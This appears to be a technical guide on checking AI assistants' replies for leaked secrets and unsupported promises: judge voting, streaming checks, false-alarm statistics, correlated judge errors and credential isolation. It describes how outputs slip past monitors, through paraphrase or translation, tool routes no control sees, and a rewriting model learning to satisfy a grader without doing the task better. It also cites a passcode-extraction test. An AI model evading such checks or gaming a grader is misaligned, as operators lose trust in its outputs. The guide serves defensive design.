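
The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and that each has the same chance of producing a bad reply and the same chance of that reply passing the check. In practice, these chances vary by question. If a customer asks about an unclear part of the returns policy, the model may write a wrong answer on every attempt.

In the extreme case, the model always answers 95% of questions correctly and always gets the other 5% wrong. The overall share of bad candidates is still 5%. But if the check has an independent 10% chance of missing a wrong answer on each attempt, 27% of the questions the model gets wrong receive a bad reply within three attempts. That is 1,355 bad replies per 100,000 questions instead of 534. With unlimited attempts, all 5,000 of those questions eventually receive a bad reply, as they would with no check.

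*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that when a model needed many attempts at a mathematical problem to produce an answer that passed a checker, human experts were more likely to find that the answer was wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concludes from coding tasks that if a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, more attempts can't raise accuracy above a certain ceiling. A reply that passes on its third attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on its first, so an operator might send it to a stricter check.

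Telling the model what failed breaks the independence in order to lower b on the next attempt, but the explanation can also raise m. If the message is "Do not promise a refund", the model might write "You won't be out of pocket", which makes the same promise in words the check may not recognise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this risk in a system that rewrites prompts automatically. The rewriting model remembers each objection to its earlier drafts, so it can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task better. Wahi limits each kind of retry to three attempts.

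A safer explanation gives the facts: "The kettle arrived 150 days ago, and the policy allows refunds for 30 days." The model can use these facts to write a correct answer, and they reveal little about how the check works.

### Repeated checking with regeneration

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have several copies of a judge model vote on each candidate reply. If at least k of the n judges approve, the software releases the reply. Otherwise, the model that wrote it writes a completely new one without feedback on why the last one failed.

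If a single judge approves a certain kind of reply with probability q, the chance that the reply passes the vote is

p = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges from n. Calculating p for bad replies gives m in the earlier formula, and calculating it for good replies gives a. The average cost, in multiples of the cost of writing one reply, is (1 + nc) / s, where c is the cost of one judge's vote.

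The method was tested on two tasks with older OpenAI models. In one, GPT-4o mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 held a passcode, and the user sent a message designed to extract it. Six judges voted each time.

| Result | Maths problem | Passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Bad candidates in a first sample | 62% | 22% |
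| Chance that one judge approves a bad reply | 21% | 18% |
| Chance that one judge approves a good reply | 73% | 95% |
| Predicted share of bad replies after voting | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Measured share | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Candidates written for 1,000 released | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Cost compared with no check | 6.6 times | About 11 times |

(The last cost comes from applying their formula to the number of candidates. Their paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but the formula reproduces their predictions only with three.)

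The passcode result is less impressive than a fall from 22% to 3.2% suggests. The judges rejected 137 candidates, one of them wrongly, and approved 32 bad ones. So 168 of the 1,137 candidates were bad, or about 15%, and the vote missed 19% of those 168. If each judge had the same 18% chance of missing any bad reply, the vote should have missed only 8%. Most of the judges miss some leaks, presumably the subtler ones, and extra votes from the same model do little to catch those. Watts and Sokol's second estimate, which allows for some leaks being harder to catch than others, predicted 4.2%.

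The paper proves that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises, if the reply the judges are most likely to approve is a good one. From this it projects one failure in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. But it estimates approval rates from at most 100 candidates per task, too few to show whether one reply in a million would fool every judge. It acknowledges that nobody can fully guarantee the condition on the judges and recommends new tests for each high-stakes use.

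### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Most chat services stream their replies, displaying the text as the model writes it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which text first appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. However, the streaming setting in that test showed customers the text before checking it.

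A credential rule can work safely on a stream with very little delay. Suppose the rule recognises keys of at most 40 characters. An unfinished key then takes up at most the last 39 characters of the text. If the software always holds those back, the reader has seen none of the key when its last character arrives and the rule finds a match. In general, a pattern of at most L characters requires holding back L − 1 characters. vLLM, a program for running language models, uses the same calculation to hide "stop strings", phrases that end a reply.

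At 80 tokens a second and about four characters a token, 39 characters take an eighth of a second. L has to include any surrounding text that the rule uses. The rule for Strava keys, which looks for the word "strava" within 40 characters of a 40-character key, needs an L of about 86. Some login tokens have no maximum length, so the software has to hold everything from the start of the token to its end.

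Promises have no such limit, because a later sentence can change what an earlier one means. A reply might begin with "You can have a full refund", continue with three sentences about packaging, and then add "This applies only if the kettle arrived in the last 30 days." A check on the first sentence alone would flag a reply that is correct as a whole. If the check passes that sentence and the connection drops before the condition arrives, the customer is left with an unconditional offer.

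The opposite order, with the harmless sentence first, is easier to handle. "We refund damaged goods within 30 days" is true, and the unsupported promise appears only when the model adds "Yours qualifies". A check that reads each new sentence together with everything before it can stop the second sentence in time.

### What streaming products do

Products differ in whether they check text before or after the reader sees it, and their defaults differ too.

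- NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes checks on chunks of 200 tokens, each with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. By default, the reader receives each chunk before the check runs. Developers can reverse that order.
- AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the opposite default, which holds each chunk until the check has finished. The faster mode shows text immediately and can't mask private data.
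- OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* makes waiting for the whole reply the default, and warns that with streaming, forbidden text may briefly appear.
- Portkey, a gateway for model requests, sends its verdict after the last piece of text and leaves the customer's application to decide what to do.
- A policy for MuleSoft's gateway checks ordinary replies but doesn't check streamed ones at all.

Even if the text appears only briefly, someone can copy a key or take a screenshot of an offer. If the reader is another program, it may already have acted on the text.

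Smaller chunks reduce the delay but give the check less context. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* warns that checks on 128-token chunks may miss violations that span two chunks, and recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks such as hallucination detection. Amazon's checks on streamed agent replies run every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), and many offers are longer than that.

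Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, propose a compromise. Their software holds back one sentence and checks it, together with the text so far, while the model writes the next. They simulated the delay using replies of 160 tokens in 16 short chunks and a check that takes 36 milliseconds. The times to first text below follow from their figures at 80 tokens a second and leave out the wait before the model starts writing:

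| Design | Text first appears after | Delay added by the checks | What the reader may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply | 2.04 seconds | 36 ms | Only a reply that passed |
| Pause for a check after each chunk | 0.16 seconds | 576 ms | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.16 seconds | 36 ms | Earlier chunks that passed |
| Release during the check | Almost at once | None | Bad text, until the verdict |

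The overlap works because the model takes longer to write a chunk than the software takes to check it. At 320 tokens a second it no longer does, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. A model judge that takes several seconds to compare an offer with a policy would fall behind at any of these speeds. Repeated checks also give a good reply more chances to be wrongly flagged, which happened at least once to 7.4% of harmless replies. The system looks for harmful content, so its accuracy on unsupported promises is unknown.

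The kitchen shop loses little by waiting two seconds for a complete reply, and it can show fixed text such as "Checking our returns policy" in the meantime. If it wants to stream some answers, it should choose them by the kind of question, such as how to descale a kettle. In conversations about orders, prices or refunds, it should hold every reply until the whole reply has been checked.

### What happens when the checker is down?

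The operator has to decide beforehand whether replies should go out unchecked if the checker crashes, times out or loses its connection to the order records. Engineers call releasing them "failing open" and withholding them "failing closed".

Defaults also differ on what happens when a check fails to run. Mend's guardrails library, like OpenAI's, carries on unless the developer chooses a stricter setting. Akka, which sells a platform for running agents, withholds the text if a required check has an error or times out. The company reasons that a check that fails open would stop working under heavy load, when the operator most needs it.

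When the checker is unavailable, withholding replies is the better default for both secrets and offers. A shop can tolerate an hour in which its assistant replies only with a link to the returns policy and a phone number, and a credential rule that runs on the shop's own server should rarely fail. An operator whose users need urgent information has a harder choice, but it can prepare approved answers to the most important questions and release those without the checker.

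Missing data is more dangerous than a crash because it may not look like a failure. Suppose a rule blocks a refund if the kettle arrived more than 30 days ago. If the delivery date is missing, poorly written software may evaluate "more than 30 days" as false and approve the refund. *LEANGUARD* treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than as "false", and permits a tool call only if every relevant part of the rule runs without an error.

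### Secrets in logs and outside services

Many systems that catch a key in a reply also save a copy of it. Guardrails AI logs every failure, and Akka writes the withheld text to a permanent record. The operator needs some record to investigate leaks and correct false alarms, but a log of complete failed replies accumulates the organisation's secrets, and often more staff can read the log than can access the systems that originally held them.

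When a reply fails because it contains a credential, the log can hold the masked reply, the type of credential, the rule that matched and a keyed hash of the credential. The hash shows whether the same credential has leaked before, without the log storing the credential itself. When a reply fails because of an offer, the shop should mask any credentials and keep the rest of the text, since the exact wording of the offer may matter in a dispute. It should limit who can read that text and for how long. The same limits should apply to debugging tools, which may record the candidate reply before the check has run.

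An outside checking service raises a larger problem because it receives every reply. Even a correct answer to Dana about her parcel would send her address to another company. The operator can reduce this exposure by first running credential and personal-data rules on its own machines, then sending the masked text to the service. A judge can compare "[name] ordered the kettle 150 days ago" with the returns policy without knowing who the customer is.

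### Emails, code and tool calls

The assistant can also send text through a tool. When it emails a customer, the message is in a tool call, and the final chat reply may be only "I've sent you the details." That reply would pass a check even if the email contained someone else's address and an invented discount.

*AgentLeak* (2026) measured how much a check on final replies can miss when several agents work together. Across 4,979 runs with five models, private data leaked in 27.2% of final outputs but in 68.8% of the messages between agents. An audit of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of the violations. A leak to another agent inside the same company usually does less harm than a leak to a stranger, but the data may end up in a log or in a later email that nobody checks.

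The operator therefore needs a check at each exit:

- **Email and text messages.** The check runs before the sending tool does, and compares personal data with the recipients, including anyone copied in, instead of the person in the chat. The sender can't reliably recall an email, but nobody is watching it arrive word by word, so the software has time for a slow check.
- **Files and attachments.** The software has to extract the text first, and should withhold a file that it can't read.
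- **Code.** Credential rules should run before the agent saves code to a shared repository or publishes it.
- **Links.** The check should read the full web address, which can contain private data that the visible text doesn't show.
- **Other tool calls.** A call that creates a discount code or issues a refund commits the shop without any sentence for a promise detector to find, so the check has to compare the values in the call with the policy.

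These checks can be fast. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports that fixed rules took 0.1 milliseconds to check a tool call, while a small language model took about 800.

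## How often do checks miss bad replies or block good ones?

A check that takes a tenth of a millisecond can run at every point where replies leave the system, but each added check introduces its own errors. Vendors' tests are a poor guide to how common those errors will be, mainly because bad replies are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set.

### When bad replies are rare

Suppose an assistant writes a million replies and 100 of them leak a secret. A check with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would give these results:

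| | Check flags it | Check releases it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good reply | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, a precision of 0.94%. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 good replies.

The check still stops 95 leaks out of 100. Whether that justifies 9,999 false alarms depends on what happens to flagged replies. Masking one string in each reply would trouble few customers. Having staff read all 10,094 would be slow, and reviewers who see about a hundred false alarms for every leak may stop looking carefully.

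The same check would score very well in many published tests. TrueFoundry, which sells guardrail software, compared products on 400 samples per task, about half of them bad. On 200 bad samples and 200 good ones, the check would catch 190 of the bad ones and raise two false alarms, for a precision of 99%. The higher share of bad samples in tests helps explain why the commitment checker was so much less precise on ordinary chats than on test requests.

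### False alarms from several checks

If ten checks each wrongly flag 0.5% of good replies, and their errors are independent, the share of good replies that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Suppose ten checks each wrongly flag 0.5% of good replies. Together they would flag 0.5% of good replies if they all flagged the same ones, and 5% if they never overlapped. If their errors were independent, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of good replies to keep the total at 1%.

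Customers usually receive several replies in a conversation. If the checks wrongly stop 4.9% of good replies, a conversation with eight good replies has about a one in three chance of having at least one stopped, again assuming independent errors. An operator should therefore measure the false alarm rate of the whole set of checks, both per reply and per conversation.

### Choosing a threshold

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* advises operators to favour whichever error does less harm to their product. If a checker's score is a reliable estimate of p, the probability that a reply is bad, the operator can calculate the threshold from the losses due to a miss (M), a blocked good reply (B) and a human review (R).

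- Releasing the reply costs pM on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − p)B on average.
- Reviewing it costs R, if the reviewer always decides correctly.

Let p be the probability that a reply is bad, M the loss from releasing a bad reply, B the loss from blocking a good one, and R the loss from reviewing a reply. Without reviewers, blocking has a lower expected loss than releasing when p is above B / (M + B). With reviewers, review has the lowest expected loss when p is between R / M and 1 − R / B. If R is greater than B, review never has the lowest expected loss.

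The kitchen shop might estimate its costs like this (the figures are invented):

| | Possible API key | Possible unsupported refund |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss (M) | $20,000 | $100 |
| Cost of a wrongful block (B) | $0.50 | $20 |
| Cost of a review (R) | $4 | $4 |
| Release | Below 0.0025% | Below 4% |
| Send to a person | Never | 4% to 80% |
| Mask or withhold | Above 0.0025% | Above 80% |

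Masking a harmless string does so little damage that the shop should mask anything with more than a one in 40,000 chance of being a live key. Few classifiers produce scores accurate enough to identify that threshold, so in practice the shop should mask every string that fits a key format.

The right threshold for reviewing an offer depends on the amount. If missing an error costs about $7,000, as with BMW Toronto's buyback offer, a $4 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.06%, so a person should review almost every such offer.

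These thresholds work only if the score is a real probability. A classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad replies will overestimate the risk in ordinary traffic. Suppose only one reply in 1,000 is bad, and the classifier gives a reply a 90% chance of being bad, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the real odds of 1 to 999 gives 9 to 999, so the true chance is about 0.9%. The shop would withhold a refund offer at 90% but release it at 0.9%.

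### How many labelled replies does a claim need?

Suppose a check misses none of the n bad replies in a test. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of that result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. Once this chance falls below 5%, the test supports a claim that the miss rate is below m, at the usual 95% confidence. That takes about 3/m bad replies:

| Claimed miss rate | Bad replies needed, with no misses | Bad replies needed, with one miss | Replies to read to find the first number, if one in 10,000 is bad |
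|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 590,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 3 million |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 30 million |

Few organisations can read three million replies, so testers usually plant bad ones, for example by giving the assistant mock keys. The result applies only to leaks like the planted ones. The test replies also have to be independent, because 300 variations on one template are much weaker evidence than 300 unrelated leaks.

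Reading replies that the check has released runs into the same problem. If staff read 10,000 of them and find no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 in a million. The assistant in the first example leaked secrets in only 100 replies per million before any check, so this audit couldn't show whether the check had stopped any leaks.

Even if a check caught all of TrueFoundry's roughly 200 bad samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. That rate may be good enough for protecting a customer's phone number, but the test result would be weak support for a claim that a product "never" leaks.

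### Comparisons of whole guardrails

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is one of the few comparisons that reports output checks separately. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. In early 2025 its researchers tested three cloud platforms, which they did not name, with the same language model and the strictest settings. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones:

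| Platform | Harmless prompts the input check blocked | Good replies the output check blocked | Malicious prompts the input check blocked | Replies to malicious prompts the output check blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 65 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 112 | 1 |
| 3 | 131 | 0 | 114 | 0 |

The output checks rarely blocked a good reply, though a count of zero in 1,000 is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 0.3%. The last column doesn't measure recall, because the model often refused malicious requests itself, so the output check had nothing to catch. Unit 42 also switched off grounding checks, so the test gives no information about unsupported promises. The harmless prompts differed from what a shop's customers would ask. They covered photography, general knowledge, maths and code, and 95 of the 131 that Platform 3 blocked were maths questions.

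Most other comparisons score only users' messages. Artificial Analysis, for example, used 7,232 prompts and left the assistant's reply empty. It ran its tests in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models were among those compared.

The same product's false alarm rate can vary widely with the material. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged 90% of one set of harmless legal queries in *Poly-Guard* (2025), while Llama Guard 4 flagged 63% and LLM Guard flagged none. The false alarm rate alone is not enough to choose a checker, because one that never flags anything also has no false alarms.

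False alarm rates also depend on where the check runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for AI systems that control robots. The same Llama Guard model raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 18.4% at the planning stage. A vendor's figure for checking users' messages may therefore not predict how well the product checks replies.

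#### Languages

The language of a prompt can affect a safety classifier's performance more than the choice of product does. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), from the makers of a guardrail platform, reports that WildGuard's F1 score on prompts was 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard fell only from 91.2 to 84.9, while Llama Guard 3 scored similarly low in both languages, at 50.0 and 46.6. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service also caught fewer unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English.

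These tests concern harmful content in users' messages. A rule for API keys should work equally well in any language, but a check on promises has to understand the sentence, so the shop should test it in every language its assistant uses. It should also have people label some of the test replies, because *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that model judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle cases.

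#### Delay

Some customers may wait much longer than the average delay. *Gate AI* (2026), a seller's evaluation of its own product, reports a mean delay of 104 milliseconds and a median of 53 milliseconds. About 90% of requests need only a quick first stage. The rest go through a second stage, and the slowest 5% take at least 571 milliseconds. The paper's comparison with rival products is weak because their delays came from other papers, so the products may not have run on the same hardware or text.

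Some designs are far slower. In the robot tests, one guardrail made safe tasks take about 20 times as long.

### Four designs compared at Uber

The Uber engineers who built *Persona Guardrail* considered four designs for checking users' messages and the agent's replies. The first compares the text with stored examples by embedding similarity. The second uses a classifier trained on examples for each agent. In the third, a language model reads the text and a description of what the agent may do, then answers "allow" or "block". The fourth, a hybrid, uses embeddings for clear cases and sends the rest to the language model.

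| Design | Accuracy | Performance across different agents | Difficulty of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Low | Low | High |
| Trained classifier | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | High | High | High |
| Language model | High | High | Low |

The paper gives no figures to support these ratings, so they are the engineers' judgment. The engineers chose the language model, a version of Qwen3 that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. On one machine, 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds, excluding network delays. A smaller model was unusable because it approved only 49% to 67% of harmless messages.

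They then tested different instructions for the chosen model on 2,000 messages, of which 996 were bad and 1,004 good:

| What the model received | Bad messages approved | Good messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 249 | 37 |
| A list of what the agent may do | 99 | 37 |
| The same list, revised after studying errors | 47 | 36 |
| A list of what it may not do | 488 | 87 |
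| The revised list and the forbidden list | 20 | 82 |

The list of forbidden behaviour caught most attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests that fell outside the agent's job. Nobody can list all such requests in advance. For the kitchen shop, this favours listing the offers its assistant may make rather than the ones it may not.

The engineers preferred the revised list alone to the combination because its overall accuracy was higher. That comparison depends on half the test messages being bad. If 1% of real messages were bad, adding the forbidden list would catch about 27 more bad messages per 100,000 and block about 4,500 more good ones. Adding it would be worthwhile only if a miss did at least 167 times as much harm as a wrongful block. At the same 1% rate, the revised list's precision would fall from 96% to about 21%.

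The test also favoured the system because the engineers used the same lists to label the messages and to instruct the model, though later revisions of the list also did well on messages that hadn't been used to revise it. The scores combine users' messages with replies, so the accuracy on replies alone is unknown. The paper reports that in live use the system wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%, but it doesn't give the number of messages behind those rates.

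### Actions that no check sees

A recall figure covers only the text or actions that reach the check. If the shop's check catches 95% of leaks in chat replies but never receives the emails that contain a fifth of all leaks, it catches 76% of all leaks.

Toyoda and colleagues studied this gap for agents' actions. Their guardscope study lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections, background processes and scheduled jobs. They worked out which routes a control would always check from different positions:

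| Position of the control | Routes it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A gateway for tool calls sent over the web | 1 |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 |
| Both together | 5 |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 |

The kernel is the core program that handles every file and network operation on a computer. Five routes, including background processes and scheduled jobs, bypass every control placed above the kernel, so combining those controls still leaves those routes open. A control in the kernel covers much more but detects only low-level operations, such as which file a program opened, so it couldn't distinguish a promised refund from a delivery update.

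The team then ran 15 test actions, which used four of the 15 routes. The other 11 routes were only analyzed. With a gateway and a permission system together, eight actions took effect without any check. A real kernel product also missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored fewer operations than it could have from its position. An action counts as checked even if the control judges it wrongly, so these results measure coverage, not accuracy.

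### Why a second model is not an independent check

An operator worried about misses might add another model judge. This helps less than expected if both models make the same mistakes, because they will agree and nothing will alert the operator. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim:

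p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one accepts 10% and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The worst case is 5%, when the weaker checker accepts every false claim the better one accepts and so adds no protection.

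A common way to reduce errors that checkers share is to use models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using two methods to extract the models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second checker's accuracy can matter more than which company made it.

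Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, as an NLI classifier does. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges with average error correlation ρ is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so error rates should be lower when judges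 check replies against a clear returns policy, though they may still be wrong on the same replies.

(A panel's average can also mislead. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that it doesn't show where another verifier would help, since an extra vote matters only when it can change the verdict.)

Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made errors that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

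Different kinds of checkers can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. On the errors each model was most confident about, ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other. If the errors were independent, the judges would have repeated them about half the time. Sending uncertain cases from the cheap model to a judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The tests covered grading of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, so the figures could differ for leaked secrets and unsupported promises.

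Giving the judges better evidence appears to help more than adding judges. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims after changing a number or a name in each. Without a source, the models all accepted the same false claim more often than independent errors would predict, 3 times as often for wrong numbers and 18 times as often for wrong names. With a trusted reference, they never all accepted a false claim, though the test had only 300 false claims of each kind, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The references were also known to be correct and relevant. When the judges got passages from an ordinary search instead, they approved fewer true claims. A shop will probably gain more from giving one judge the right policy and order record than from paying for two more judges without them.

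## What can a check on the text not settle, and what can be done instead?

Even a judge with the right policy and order record sees only text, and some questions about secrets and promises depend on things outside it. Suppose the kitchen shop will stop selling its Alba kettle on 1 June and wants to keep this quiet until it has sold its stock. The operator adds the phrase "stop selling the Alba" to the output check's list:

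| Candidate reply | Does it contain the phrase? | Does the customer learn the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| "We'll stop selling the Alba on 1 June." | Yes | Yes |
| "The Alba won't be in our range this summer." | No | Most of it |
| "Nous ne vendrons plus l'Alba à partir du 1er juin." | No | Yes, if she reads French |
| "If you want an Alba, I'd order one before June." | No | She can probably guess |
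| The first reply again, after a public announcement | Yes | No, it is no longer a secret |

A rule can answer the question in the middle column with certainty, but no rule can answer the one in the last column, because that depends on what the sentence means and what the customer already knows. A model judge given the secret would probably catch the paraphrase and the translation. The hint is harder to catch because the same sentence would be ordinary advice before a price rise.

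A promise can also build up over several replies. The assistant might write "We give full refunds for delivery damage", then "A crack on arrival counts as delivery damage", and finally "Yours does sound as if it arrived cracked." No single message offers this customer a refund, but anyone who reads all three would expect one. A check that receives only the latest reply can't catch this. A judge with the whole conversation might, though it would have to determine which message completed the promise.

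### A limit in theory

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove that a check that judges meaning from the output alone can be forced to either allow everything or block everything. This happens when the model can follow any instruction to transform its output reversibly and the check can't know which transformations the reader can reverse.

The assumption is strong. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes and may not follow every such instruction, although access to other software makes them better able to do so. The proof also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how many leaks a check will miss in ordinary use.

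The theorem does not apply to rules about form, since a program can always decide whether a string is present, but a reply that passes such a rule may still convey the forbidden meaning. The paper describes one exception, in which the model can send only outputs from a pre-approved list. This prevents unexpected replies, but it also removes most of the reason for using a language model.

### Harmless answers that add up

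Database researchers have long studied a related problem, in which each answer is acceptable alone but together they disclose someone's record. Suppose an AI assistant is allowed to tell managers how many sick days a team took, but not how many any one person took. A manager asks for the total for a team made up of Ana, Ben and Sam and gets 15, then asks for the total without Sam and gets 10. Each reply gives only a group total, but the manager now knows that Sam took five days.

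An output check that reads one reply at a time would release both replies. To stop the second, it has to keep a record of the first and work out what the two disclose together. Database researchers call software that does this a query auditor. Auditing gets harder as the history grows, and it doesn't stop two managers from comparing the answers they received separately.

The operator can avoid much of this by limiting which questions can be asked, for example by publishing one total per team each quarter. The operator can also add random errors to the answers, an alternative listed in Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*.

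Customers can discover some secrets through ordinary use. If the shop's handbook sets a confidential limit of $150 on goodwill refunds, a customer who asks for $200, then $175, then $150 can estimate the limit from which requests the shop accepts. The shop can't both apply the limit consistently and hide it from everyone who haggles.

### How a refusal can disclose something

An auditor may also give away information by refusing to answer. Shmatikov presents an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim that uses unlabeled numbers, which could be sick days. The manager learns that the three employees took 15 days in total, then asks for the most days any one of them took.

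The highest figure must be at least 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. If it is above 5, the answer doesn't show who took that many days. If it is exactly 5, all three people took five days. An auditor that refuses only when the true answer would expose someone will therefore refuse only when the highest figure is 5, so the manager can work out all three figures from the refusal.

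In another of Shmatikov's examples, three values lie between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. This reveals that both are near 0 or both are near 100, because only then would their sum disclose them that closely. The auditor then releases the sum of the second and third, which is 50. Since the second value can't be near 100, the refusal and this answer together reveal that the first two values are at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

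*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed an auditor whose refusals reveal nothing about the data. It decides whether to answer using only the questions so far and the earlier answers, which the person asking already knows. When the total is 15, everyone may have taken five days, so this auditor always refuses to give the highest figure. The manager could have predicted the refusal and so learns nothing from it. The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the figures are 2, 4 and 9, although the answer would then be harmless.

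An ordinary output check decides whether to release a reply after reading it, and the reply may contain the secret. Suppose customers ask whether products will be cheaper next week. For the toaster, the model writes "No sale is planned", and the check releases the reply. For the kettle, the model writes "Yes, 20% off from Monday", and the check replaces this with "I can't help with that." Anyone who asks about both products can guess from the refusal that the kettle is going on sale.

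The shop can prevent this by giving the same refusal to every question about future prices, whatever the true answer. It has to base the decision to refuse on the question, so software can make that decision before the model writes anything. Customers lose some honest and useful answers as a result.

### Why imperfect checks are still useful

These arguments matter most when someone is trying to obtain a secret. Many leaks are accidental, such as when a debugging message prints a token or an order lookup returns the whole record. In these cases, nobody has asked the model to disguise anything, so a leaked key usually appears in its normal format, which a rule can match.

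The same miss rate has very different consequences in the two situations. If 100 unrelated leaks reach a check that misses 5% of them, it stops about 95. But if one determined person gets the model to write the same password in 50 replies, and the check has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

An operator should therefore keep the check to catch accidents, but shouldn't rely on it to protect a secret that would be disastrous to leak even once. Other designs can keep that secret from the model, or at least from readers who shouldn't see it.

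### Keeping credentials away from the model

The kettle reply could contain the shop's API key only because the key was somewhere in the model's input. The model doesn't need the key. It can send the order number to separate software, which adds the key, contacts the order system and returns the delivery date. The model then can't repeat, translate or hint at the key, because it has never received it.

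The same method works for data that has to pass from one tool to another. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can replace a tool's result with a variable name. If a user wants three emails copied into a Slack message, the model receives only a name such as "#read_emails_0". It puts that name in its request to Slack, and the software substitutes the emails just before sending. The team tested variables as a way to hide untrusted text, but the design can hide confidential text too.

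Software that holds a key also has to control where the key goes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers an agent that needs an API key to deploy a program. An access rule would correctly allow the agent to use the key, so the operator must also ensure the key goes only to the deployment service.

Separation leaves some risks:

- **A tool can return the key.** An error message may include the full request, with the key in it, so a credential rule should check tool results before the model reads them.
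- **The model can still use the key's powers.** If the key allows access to every order, a mistaken request can fetch the wrong one. The shop should issue a key that can do only what the assistant needs.
- **The assistant's behaviour can reveal hidden data.** Costa and colleagues note that their guarantee covers direct copying of data, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant asks for identification only when a customer's fraud score is high, the request itself discloses something about the score.

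### Checking permission before fetching data

The operator can't always keep personal data from the model, because the assistant may have to discuss it, but can make sure the model receives only what the current reader is allowed to see. When Dana asks about her parcel, the order software should take her customer number from the login session and return only her orders. A request for another customer's orders will then return nothing, whatever in the conversation prompted it.

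The software should also return as few fields as possible. Dana may see her delivery date but not the fraud score stored in the same record.

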